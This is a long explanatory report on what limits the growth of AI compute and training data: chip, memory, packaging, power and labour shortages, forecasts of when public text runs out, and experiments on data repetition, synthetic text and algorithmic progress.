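On these estimates, each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the lead time. Investors would face that delay only once if they ordered everything at once, but Epoch AI expects them to scale up in steps because nobody knows how profitable the next scale-up will be. They pay for perhaps ten times as much compute, wait to see what the resulting models earn, and decide whether to continue. Each step takes longer than the one before, so growth slows. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

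Epoch AI acknowledged the effect might be less than half as large. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the typical one to two years. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the money, and investors may find ways to judge a model's value without waiting for its sales.

In 2026 many buyers acted early to secure supply. AMD, a rival of Nvidia, used to plan one or two years ahead with its suppliers and now plans three to five, according to the investor newsletter Money Morning (*The Chip Shortage Just Got a 2027 Date Stamp*, 2026). Big customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). Chip makers had been more cautious. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, did not raise its capital spending above its earlier peak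 until 2025 (Chiam, Xie and Wang, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, 2026), although the AI boom had begun in late 2022. Lead times still caused a shortage, but the hesitation came more from chip suppliers than from AI investors.

### Chips, memory and packaging in late 2026

At a ceremony in Arizona in December 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked to customers that he had no more wafers to share. Mint's *‘No more wafers’* reports that AMD's chief executive then walked on stage and asked for more.

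In 2025, wafers were the easiest part of an AI chip to obtain. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value that year, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor wafers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. Most of the other wafers went into phones, computers and networking equipment, so AI companies could get more by outbidding the makers of those products. For more packaging or memory, they had to wait for new capacity.

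AI companies are running out of chip-making capacity to take over from other products. In 2026 the main AI chips began moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre (3nm) process, which already made processors for phones and laptops. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of 3nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. At 86%, taking every remaining wafer would give AI companies only about a sixth more. After that, their chip supply could grow only as fast as TSMC adds capacity or moves AI chips to its newer 2nm process.

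TSMC could not install more machines because it had no cleanroom space for them. In March, Chiam and colleagues expected it to fall short of demand for the next two years. Wei's building schedule fits that forecast fairly well. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that one new 3nm factory will start mass production in the first half of 2027 and another in the first half of 2028. TSMC also plans to more than double its 2nm capacity in 2027.

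Memory is at least as scarce. According to Epoch AI, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) replaced packaging as the main bottleneck in 2025 and will stay scarce through 2027, because all three big suppliers have effectively sold out. New plants will not help soon. IntuitionLabs' *HBM, DRAM & AI Demand* (2026) reports that two of SK Hynix's projects are not due until 2028–2029.

Memory makers can switch ordinary memory capacity to HBM, but they get far fewer bits from it. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM uses about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and that the ratio is rising towards four. They also estimate that a 25% fall in sales of phones and other consumer devices would free enough ordinary memory to equal nearly 80% of the HBM that AI needed in 2026. At three to one, the same wafers would yield only about a quarter of the HBM needed. Their main forecast was a fall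 of 10–15%, which memory makers had probably already planned for.

Packaging capacity has grown fastest. TSMC's rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to over 106,000 in 2026, with a target of 227,000 for 2027, according to industry estimates in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought the shortage was easing. By September, packaging was scarce, as were 3nm and 2nm wafers, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*.

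These reports need not conflict. Chiam and colleagues explain that TSMC sizes its packaging plants to match the wafers it expects to produce, because any excess capacity would sit idle, so even a modest surprise leaves packaging short again. The newest chips also take longer to test. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Blackwell needs three to four times as much testing time as the previous generation, and that its successor, Rubin, may need up to seven times as much. Waiting times for some factory equipment, previously three to six months, are now as long as eight months.

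Fixing one shortage achieves little by itself because the parts have to arrive together. Chiam and colleagues calculated that shifting a quarter of the 3nm wafers used for smartphones to AI would let TSMC make about 700,000 more Rubin chips, but only if memory and packaging were also available.

### Power, finance and skilled workers

AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI also estimates that chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If the world's AI compute grows 2.6-fold a year, power capacity therefore has to grow about 1.9-fold (2.6/1.4). That means adding some 26 GW in 2026 and nearly 50 GW in 2027. During its rapid build-out of gas plants in the 2000s, the United States added a net 25 GW of gas capacity a year. Data centres can meet some of their demand from spare capacity in existing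 power stations, but growth at this pace would soon use it up.

Grid equipment also causes delays. In *The Bottleneck You Can't Code Your Way Out Of*, Kahn writes that a standard transformer, which converts electricity from one voltage to another, takes an average of 128 weeks to arrive, and that large high-voltage ones can take three to four years. Kahn also cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that power will constrain 40% of AI data centres by 2027. The newsletter gives these figures second-hand. A data centre waiting for part of its power may still open on a smaller scale.

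Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But much of the capacity companies have announced has not been built yet. Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre programme, had 0.3 GW running in April 2026, with six more US sites under construction and more than 9 GW projected by 2029.

Finance is a different kind of limit because it depends on what lenders and shareholders believe. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Once it does, the companies will have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding at the same rate. They can do so for years if investors expect large profits, but a loss of confidence could stop the expansion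 long before wafers or power run out.

The supply of skilled workers is the least studied of these limits. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI noted that packaging plants and chip factories need specially trained workers, but it did not estimate how much this could limit the output of either. Its lead-time forecast left out the time needed to train workers, which it gave as a reason the slowdown could be worse than predicted. In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025 and blamed a shortage of workers with the skills to install the equipment.

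A US electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four to five years, about as long as Epoch AI allows for a new chip factory, so employers who start training people when the shortage appears will get little help from them this decade. In the short run, though, the supply of electricians is more like that of wafers than that of HBM, because most electricians work on homes, offices and factories, and data-centre builders can hire them away by paying more. A shortage therefore raises construction costs well before it stops construction. Far fewer people can run a leading-edge chip factory, and other industries employ hardly anyone who could replace them.

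### Which shortage is binding

Analysts disagree about which of these inputs limited AI compute in 2026. In March, Chiam and colleagues named 3nm wafers, followed by memory, and wrote that packaging and data-centre power had been the constraints in earlier years. In May, Epoch AI named memory and expected wafers to become a more serious problem later. Kahn argues that scarcity has moved from chips to power, the reverse of the shift Chiam and colleagues describe.

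A Stanford course page also identifies energy as the bottleneck, but its reasoning shows how this method can go wrong. It lists annual growth rates of 45% for chip production, 28% for memory bandwidth, 35% for networking and 15% for energy capacity, and concludes that energy is the binding constraint because it grows most slowly. But a slow-growing input doesn't limit growth while there is spare supply. The growth rates also have to be in the same units to be compared. With 15% more energy and chips that are 40% more efficient, a data centre can do about 61% more computation, so energy would support faster growth than the other inputs on the list.

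Idle chips or data centres can help show which input is scarcest. If power were the limit everywhere, chips would pile up in warehouses, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* points out, and buyers would eventually stop competing for wafers. If chips were the limit, finished data centres would stand partly empty. In late 2026 buyers were still competing hard for every part of a chip, which suggests that chips were the tighter limit worldwide. This evidence is imperfect because companies order chips long before they have somewhere to plug them in.

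Power can still be the binding constraint in particular places. Manufacturers can ship chips to whichever data centre is ready, but spare power in Texas can't supply a site in Virginia. A developer may therefore be right that the grid limits its site, while an analyst is right that TSMC limits the worldwide total. If TSMC and the memory makers expand in 2027 and 2028, power could become the worldwide limit soon afterwards, since compute will then need tens of new gigawatts every year.

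### How long can frontier developers outgrow the world?

In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic could outgrow the world's compute only until they used most of it. The same argument works for any starting share. If a group of developers holds a share s of the world's compute, and its compute grows by a factor f each year while the world's grows by w, the group will hold all of it after t years:

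t = ln(1/s) / ln(f/w)

Suppose that the leading developers together hold 40% of the world's AI compute and their compute quadruples every year. The 40% share is illustrative but reasonable, since Epoch AI thinks the five best-supplied developers probably held less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If world compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the leading developers would hold all of it in about 2.1 years. If it grows 3.3-fold a year, that would take about 4.8 years.

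The squeeze would start earlier than that. In the first case, the developers' compute rises from 0.4 to 1.6 units in the first year while the world's rises from 1 to 2.6, so they take three quarters of all the new chips. In the second year they would need 4.8 more units, and the world would add only about 4.2. Their growth overtakes the supply of new chips well before their share reaches 100%:

| Yearly growth in world compute | They need every new chip after | They hold all compute after |
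|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 3.3-fold | 4.0 years | 4.8 years |

From then on, frontier developers could keep quadrupling their compute only by taking over chips that others are already using. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it rented all of Colossus 1 from xAI. But xAI is also a frontier developer, so the deal moved compute within the group without increasing the group's share.

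Recent data support the shorter timetable. The figure of 3.3, from Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, is an average since 2022 and so includes the surge after ChatGPT's release. A November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold over a year. Epoch AI also estimated in October that the amount of compute chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

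Additions and the total stock can grow at different rates, but here the rates are similar. The stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so additions that year came to about 13 million. If additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they will reach about 33 million, and the stock will grow by a factor of 2.7. With another year of 2.5-fold growth in additions, the stock would grow by a factor of about 2.6. Epoch AI also sees signs that additions are now growing even more slowly, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive.

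The growth rate of the developers' own compute is less certain. Anthropic's spending on compute is increasing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Chips usually do more computation per dollar each year, which would make compute grow faster than spending, but rents rose in 2026, which would make it grow more slowly. If the leading group's compute grew threefold a year instead of fourfold, and the world total grew 2.6-fold a year, the group's share would take 6.4 years to rise from 40% to 100%.

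Training compute could also keep growing quickly for a time after supply tightens. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the total compute of either the world or OpenAI. A company can sustain that growth for a while by using a larger share of its compute for training and a smaller share for experiments or customers. Epoch AI's lead-time analysis allowed one to two more years for this.

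The argument's weakest part is its assumption that world supply is fixed in advance. Developers who need more chips will pay chip makers to build more. But when they already use most of the world's compute, the whole industry has to grow as fast as they do. Epoch AI suggests that yearly spending on AI chips and data centres could be about $1 trillion in 2027. Computation per dollar improves by 30% a year, so the industry would have to multiply its spending by about 3.1 (4/1.3) each year to quadruple its compute. By 2029 it would be spending over $9 trillion a year, more than 8% of what the world now produces. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI had already begun to speed up the world economy dramatically.

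## Forecasts from the stock of training data

Unlike the supply of chips, the supply of human-written text will not grow much in response to demand from AI developers, so forecasters treat it as a nearly fixed stock and estimate when training sets will grow to match it. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the stock of usable public text written by humans at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected language models to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032, later than they had forecast in 2022.

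### Two ways to size the web

One method estimates the stock of text from the number of web pages. Google does not publish the size of its index, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred it from word frequencies. If 1% of the pages in a large sample contain a certain word, and Google reports a billion results for it, the index holds about 100 billion pages. They repeated this for 100 words and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The result counts are themselves uncertain, since Google's API reports about twice as many results as its search page. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each figure gave 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

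The other method estimates the stock of text from the number of internet users. The researchers used user statistics from large platforms to estimate that people uploaded 180–500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They assumed that the average internet user had written about the same amount every year, scaled the 2024 figure by the number of users in each earlier year, and added up the yearly amounts. The total was 3,100 trillion tokens, about six times the first estimate. It includes text that search engines cannot reach, such as posts on closed social media, so they treated it as an upper bound and used the page count in their forecast.

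Villalobos and colleagues then adjusted the page count for quality and repetition. Much web text is spam or boilerplate, and models learn more when developers remove it. Based on two filtering studies, the researchers judged that developers could use 10–40% of deduplicated web text. Developers can also train on the same text several times. From experiments with repeated data, the researchers assumed that this could make the stock worth up to five times its size. As a rough check, a fifth of 510 trillion, multiplied by three for repetition, is about 306 trillion.

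The quality adjustment is the hardest to defend because there is no standard measure of text quality. Which text counts as usable depends on what the developer wants the model to do, and on how poor new text can be before the developer would rather reuse better text.

### Overtraining

To project demand, Villalobos and colleagues started from training sets of about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and gave equal weight to two forecasts. One extended the historical growth rate, 2.4-fold a year. The other worked from forecasts of training compute. With 6 FLOP per parameter per token and 20 tokens per parameter, as in Epoch AI's ceilings for 2030, a run with compute C needs a training set of:

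D = √(20C/6)

A model trained this way is compute-optimal, meaning it is the best model that its training compute can produce. The combined forecast was that training datasets would reach the size of the stock in 2028, when a compute-optimal training run would use about 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

Developers often train a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal, which is called overtraining. The model is somewhat worse than the best one the same training compute could have produced, but it costs less to run. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, about 11 times the compute-optimal ratio.

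If a developer uses k times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, the training set becomes √k times larger for the same compute. Fivefold overtraining requires 2.2 times as much text, and hundredfold overtraining requires ten times as much. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that training sets would match the stock of text earlier, in 2027 with fivefold overtraining and in 2025 with hundredfold. Which degree of overtraining is more profitable depends on how strongly customers respond to price and quality.

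Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4. If all of that had gone into pretraining, a compute-optimal model would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. A model overtrained 100-fold would have needed about 410 trillion, more than the central estimate of the whole stock.

The degree of overtraining has become harder to measure because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That is about 21 tokens per parameter if all parameters count, and about 670 if only the active ones do. The rule of 20 came from models that use every parameter for every token, so it is unclear which ratio to compare with it.

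### A crossing date from 2026 figures

A training set of D tokens that grows by a factor g each year will reach a stock of S tokens after t years:

t = ln(S/D) / ln(g)

If training datasets contain 33 trillion tokens in mid-2026, as DeepSeek's does, and grow 2.4-fold a year, they will reach the central estimate of the stock, 300 trillion tokens, in ln(300/33)/ln(2.4), or about 2.5 years. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the interval and for two other growth rates. The slower rate, 1.7-fold a year, is roughly DeepSeek's own, since it trained its previous main model, released in December 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. The faster rate is Epoch AI's estimate of the long-run trend for language models.

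| Yearly growth | Stock of 100 trillion | Stock of 300 trillion | Stock of 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | mid-2028 | late 2030 | late 2032 |
| 2.4-fold | late 2027 | early 2029 | mid-2030 |
| 3.7-fold | mid-2027 | early 2028 | early 2029 |

A tenfold error in the stock moves the date by ln(10)/ln(g) years, which is 2.6 years at the middle growth rate and 4.3 at the slowest. Errors in the growth rate matter about as much. If new writing increased the stock by 10% a year from mid-2026, the highest rate Villalobos and colleagues considered, the central date would be about four months later. Differences in how developers count tokens matter even less. *Motif 3* (2026) notes that its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under other common ways of splitting text, which would move the date by two or three months.

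The starting size is less well supported, because the developers of the most capable models rarely publish the size of their training sets. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, at 150 trillion tokens, though that figure appears to have been inferred from the model's training compute. If it is right, training sets growing 2.4-fold a year would have passed 300 trillion tokens by mid-2026.

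The sizes that developers publish have grown much more slowly. In April 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3, trained on 36 trillion tokens, and Meta released Llama 4, trained on 30 trillion. A year later DeepSeek trained on 33 trillion, and Microsoft (2026) reported 30 trillion for MAI-Thinking-1. If training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion in April 2024, the largest would have reached about 100 trillion by mid-2026. Developers may have run short of text they considered worth adding, or found better uses for the compute. The published figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

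Reaching the exhaustion threshold would not stop progress at once, because developers could keep making models larger. In the scaling law that Villalobos and colleagues used, the part of the loss that scaling can remove is:

A/N^a + B/D^b

When the amount of training data is fixed, a larger model reduces only the part of the loss that depends on the number of parameters, so progress eventually levels off. By one estimate, with 300 trillion tokens, larger models could bring gains equal to those from up to a hundredfold increase in compute when model size and data grow together. Achieving those gains with larger models alone would actually take 100 to 1,000 times more compute. That would allow another three to six years of slowing progress.

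### What developers train on

These calculations treat every training token as public human text, an assumption that is increasingly wrong and hard to correct. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases. For 27 of them, the developers had published the model's parameters but little of the data or code behind it. Developers adequately reported how much data went into training for 23 of these 27 releases, but did not adequately break the data down by subject for any of them.

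The available disclosures suggest that developers are much choosier than the stock estimate assumes. Microsoft says it crawled and processed about 1.2 trillion web pages (quoted in Willison, 2026), which matches the top of the 2024 interval for Google's whole index. At 7,000 bytes a page, that is about 2,100 trillion tokens. Even if all of MAI-Thinking-1's 30 trillion tokens came from this crawl, Microsoft would have kept only about 1.4% of the text. Some of the discarded text must have been duplicates, which the 10–40% figure already excludes, and Microsoft may have had more good text than it wanted to use.

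*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives an unusually full breakdown of the model's training data. The developers trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion unique ones. They went through their English web text 1.5 times on average and their code 2.3 times, but used only some of their web text in other languages. About 45% of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, are in English. If a fifth of the English text in the 2024 page count were usable, that would be about 46 trillion tokens. Beam's developers had 5.5 trillion, about 12% of that, but good English text was already scarce enough for them to repeat it instead of collecting more.

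A worldwide total also does not show shortages in individual languages. For *Arkios* (2026), a small model trained in English and Nepali, the developers could find only about 4.2 billion unique tokens of public Nepali text. They call this the binding constraint on the model's Nepali, because a larger model would have to repeat the same text even more often.

### Data outside the count

Private text is the most obvious reserve. In 2020 Facebook's messaging apps handled 100 billion messages a day, or about 165 trillion tokens a year at roughly 4.5 tokens per message. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that messaging apps and closed platforms each hold about a quadrillion tokens, and that using all of it would add about a year and a half before training datasets exhaust the stock of text. They doubted that anyone could use all of it, because training on private messages would violate users'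 privacy and rival companies control different parts of the stock.

Images and video would delay a data bottleneck by a similarly short time. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock at 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, counting an image or a second of video as about 30 text tokens. The video figure looks about three times too low for the inputs they list, but tripling it would add little more than a year. Developers already use some of this data. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, quotes the makers of Kimi K2.5 as saying they trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images combined.

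Synthetic data, which models generate, has no such limit on quantity. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Getting new information from synthetic data is difficult. Models trained repeatedly on their own output can become less varied and less accurate, and DeepSeek filters out mass-produced web text partly to avoid this. In 2024, the clearest successes with synthetic data were in mathematics, programming and games, where software can check the answers.

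Since then, developers have also used models to rewrite human text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token collection that drew on more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them produced mainly by rephrasing web pages. Rephrasing a page may be better than training on the same page again, but it still depends on people having written the page. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Korean company SKT instead generated training text with stronger models that other developers had released. SKT also sharply increased the share of whole software projects and of records of models using tools in its training data.

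Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of data. The developer gives a model a task, lets it try many times, and rewards the attempts that succeed. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) describes companies paying doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and building close copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon for models to practise on. Token counts are a poor measure of this supply, since one good task can generate any number of attempts. The supply depends on how fast people, with help from AI, can design varied tasks and reliable ways to grade them, so a shortage would be partly a shortage of skilled labour.

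### Better text or better use of it

How much a fixed stock of text limits AI depends on why models have been getting more performance from each unit of compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months. Its statistical model allowed for more efficient use of parameters, data or both, and nearly all the estimated progress was in the use of data. The central estimates imply that the effective size of a fixed training set doubled every nine months, while that of a fixed number of parameters doubled about every twelve years.

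At that rate, each token is as useful for training as about 2.5 tokens were a year earlier, which roughly matches the historical growth of training sets. If it continued, a model's effective supply of data would grow as fast as before even if developers stopped adding text.

The study's evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The separate estimates for data and parameters are not statistically significant, because the model can fit the same progress by raising one and lowering the other. Only the combined rate is reasonably firm. The method also cannot show whether progress came from algorithms that learn more from the same text or from developers choosing better text.

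Millidge thinks the choice of text explains much of the progress. He points out that Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes the improvement almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, much of which was synthetic and closely matched the skills that benchmarks test. He admits he offers little detailed evidence and proposes training old and new designs on old and new data to see where the gains come from.

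*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, reports a similar experiment. The researchers combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent.

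The experiment supports Millidge's view, but its largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, about 50 million times less than Grok 4. Small models have little capacity to spare for useless text, so careful selection may help them more than it helps large ones. Many design improvements exist to make large training runs possible, so small runs may understate their value. The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on a collection rich in scientific papers, legal opinions and code did worse than those trained on ordinary web pages, probably because the tests consisted mostly of multiple-choice questions in everyday English.

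Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, has moved towards Millidge's view. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he writes that better data may account for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. He is not fully convinced, because some studies that tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data or on other models' outputs still found very fast progress. His other explanation is Gundlach and colleagues' finding that new methods help mainly at large scale.

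If Millidge is right, past gains are a poor guide to how much more developers can get from a fixed stock of data. Most of the collections in the experiment on Patel's site were selections from the same archive, Common Crawl, and developers can only improve a selection so far before they need new material. Ryan Greenblatt, who is cited in the write-up of the experiment, is more hopeful, noting that automated researchers could test many ways of selecting data by training models on each selection and comparing the results. This would use more compute for experiments to ease a shortage of text.

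## Experiments that hold one input back

Trends and counts can show that an input is getting scarce, but they rarely show the effect of that scarcity, because developers' compute, data and staff have all grown together. In a controlled experiment, researchers isolate one input by training two models, or equipping two research teams, in the same way except that one gets less of that input. If they repeat this often enough to rule out chance, any remaining difference in the results must come from that input.

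To learn whether extra compute helps, experimenters have to set the amount that each run uses. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports tests in which AI coding agents could use as much of a compute budget as they liked. Runs that used more scored higher, even among runs with the same agent and model (a rank correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs). But an agent may use more compute because its search is already going well, so the correlation doesn't show that the extra compute raised the score.

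### How often text can be repeated

Experiments on data are the most advanced, because anyone can create a shortage of text by withholding some. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. In some runs they kept model size and compute fixed but reduced the amount of unique text, so the model trained on the same text several times. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion unique tokens.

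They summarised the runs in a formula for D′, the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant with an estimated value of about 15. By this formula, four passes make a text worth 3.7 times its size in unique tokens, and 16 passes make it worth about 10.5 times. No number of passes can make it worth more than 16 times its size.

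The formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition because it assumes that an extra pass over the data never does harm. In practice, a model trained on the same text too many times starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues observed this but did not model it.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes over the same text, and compared each with models of the same size that had read only fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 87–102% of a fresh one. After that, its value depended on how much text the model read per parameter. At 5 tokens per parameter, eight passes were worth no more than one, while at 300, the repeated tokens in an eight-pass run were worth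 about 65% of fresh ones on average.

They also estimated how many passes it takes for repeated tokens to fall to half the value of fresh ones, on average:

R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. R_c is about 5 passes at the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and about 10 passes at 300 tokens per parameter. The 2023 formula gives about 25 at any ratio. With five passes at half value, a text is worth about three times its size. Villalobos and colleagues allowed for up to five times in their forecast of when developers will run out of text.

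A developer that has used all the available text can repeat it fewer times as its models get larger. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes through the data fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Larger models tolerated as much repetition as small ones only if the amount of unique text grew with model size.

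These experiments also roughly indicate how much extra compute can be used on a fixed text before a model stops improving. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. That takes about 43 times the compute of a single compute-optimal pass, or 2.7 years of growth if training compute quadruples every year. Muennighoff and colleagues, using 100 million unique tokens, found the lowest loss at about 7,000 times the compute of a single pass, or 6.4 years of growth. The studies used different text and training methods, and either result could fail to hold with trillions of tokens. Because the results differ so much, the slowdown threshold for data is still poorly known.

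### Fixed text and unlimited compute

Other researchers have asked how good a model can get from a fixed body of text with unlimited compute, a setting that *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) calls compute-rich. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used only 200 million tokens of web text. With standard methods, adding passes over the text or parameters eventually made the models worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

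Much of the trouble came from the value of weight decay, which developers had copied from earlier models. Weight decay continually shrinks a model's parameters towards zero, which makes memorising harder. For the largest models, the best value was about 30 times the usual one. With weight decay tuned, the loss kept falling as the models grew. The researchers extrapolated to an infinitely large model and estimated that standard methods would need 2.29 times as much text to match it. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. For infinitely many, infinitely large models, the estimate rose to 5.17 times as much text.

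The best result they actually reached, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was 3.75 times. Training five such models for eight passes takes over 5,000 times the compute needed to train one compute-optimal model on the same text. So the method substitutes compute for data, and a developer short of both could make little use of it. Running the resulting model need not take much compute, though. The researchers trained a single 300-million-parameter model on text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model of that size.

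If the full 5.17-fold gain held at the frontier, where training sets might grow 2.4-fold a year, it would delay running out of text by about 1.9 years. Kim and colleagues expect the gain to persist with more data, but they base this on only four amounts of text, up to 1.6 billion tokens.

The researchers also tried the approach when further training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for a model trained on all 73 billion tokens with the original settings. Part of this gain came from better settings rather than ensembling. Smaller batches and repetition alone raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%.

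### Whether synthetic text adds anything

Rewriting a text can teach a model more than repeating it, but how much more varies between experiments. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) again used 200 million real tokens, and had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write up to 32 new versions of each document. Training on these along with the originals was as useful as having 1.48 times as much real text. The figure rose to 1.64 when the researchers joined all the versions of a document into one long text, and to 1.80 when they instead inserted generated explanations between parts of the original document.

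Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, report much larger gains. They trained models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of text. A small language model rephrased the text and turned it into forms such as questions and answers. They rewarded this model for writing clearly, staying faithful to the source, and producing text that the model in training had yet to learn from. For the largest model, 4 billion real tokens were worth about 22 billion when repeated and about 74 billion with the synthetic text added. With the synthetic text, that model scored slightly higher on average than one trained on 70 billion tokens of fresh text, 58.6% against 57.8%.

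Kim and colleagues mainly measured how well the model predicted ordinary web text, while Yu and Xiong used the average score on nine tests. Turning documents into questions and answers may especially help on such tests. Yu and Xiong's largest model beat the one trained on fresh text by more than five percentage points on CommonsenseQA, a question-answering test, but trailed it by more than two on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. The larger multiplier may therefore be a better measure of gains in question answering than of gains in everything a model learns from text.

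Both experiments also let in outside knowledge, because the rewriting models had been trained on far more text than the experiments allowed. Yu and Xiong tried to limit this by checking rewrites against their sources, and judged 96% of the questions and answers faithful, compared with 35% from the same model before its extra training. In a cleaner test from the 2025 study, Kim and colleagues trained a model on the 200 million tokens, had it generate more text, and trained a new model of the same size on the real and generated text together. The new model predicted web text better than the old one, so at least some of the benefit of generated text does not depend on using a generator trained on extra data.

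### Better methods that need more compute

For compute, the main question is whether better algorithms could keep AI improving if the supply of chips stopped growing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing past improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Everything they tested, including the transformer itself, gave a combined gain of 7.9 times at small scale, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

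These gains fall far short of the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. To see where the rest might come from, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at sizes up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high loss, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the compute of leading models in 2023 and estimated a 352-fold advantage.

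A better balance between model size and data multiplied the gain by a further 3.7 at that scale, and the other improvements multiplied it by 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360 times. Measured in logarithms, the two changes whose benefit depends on scale accounted for 88% of the total.

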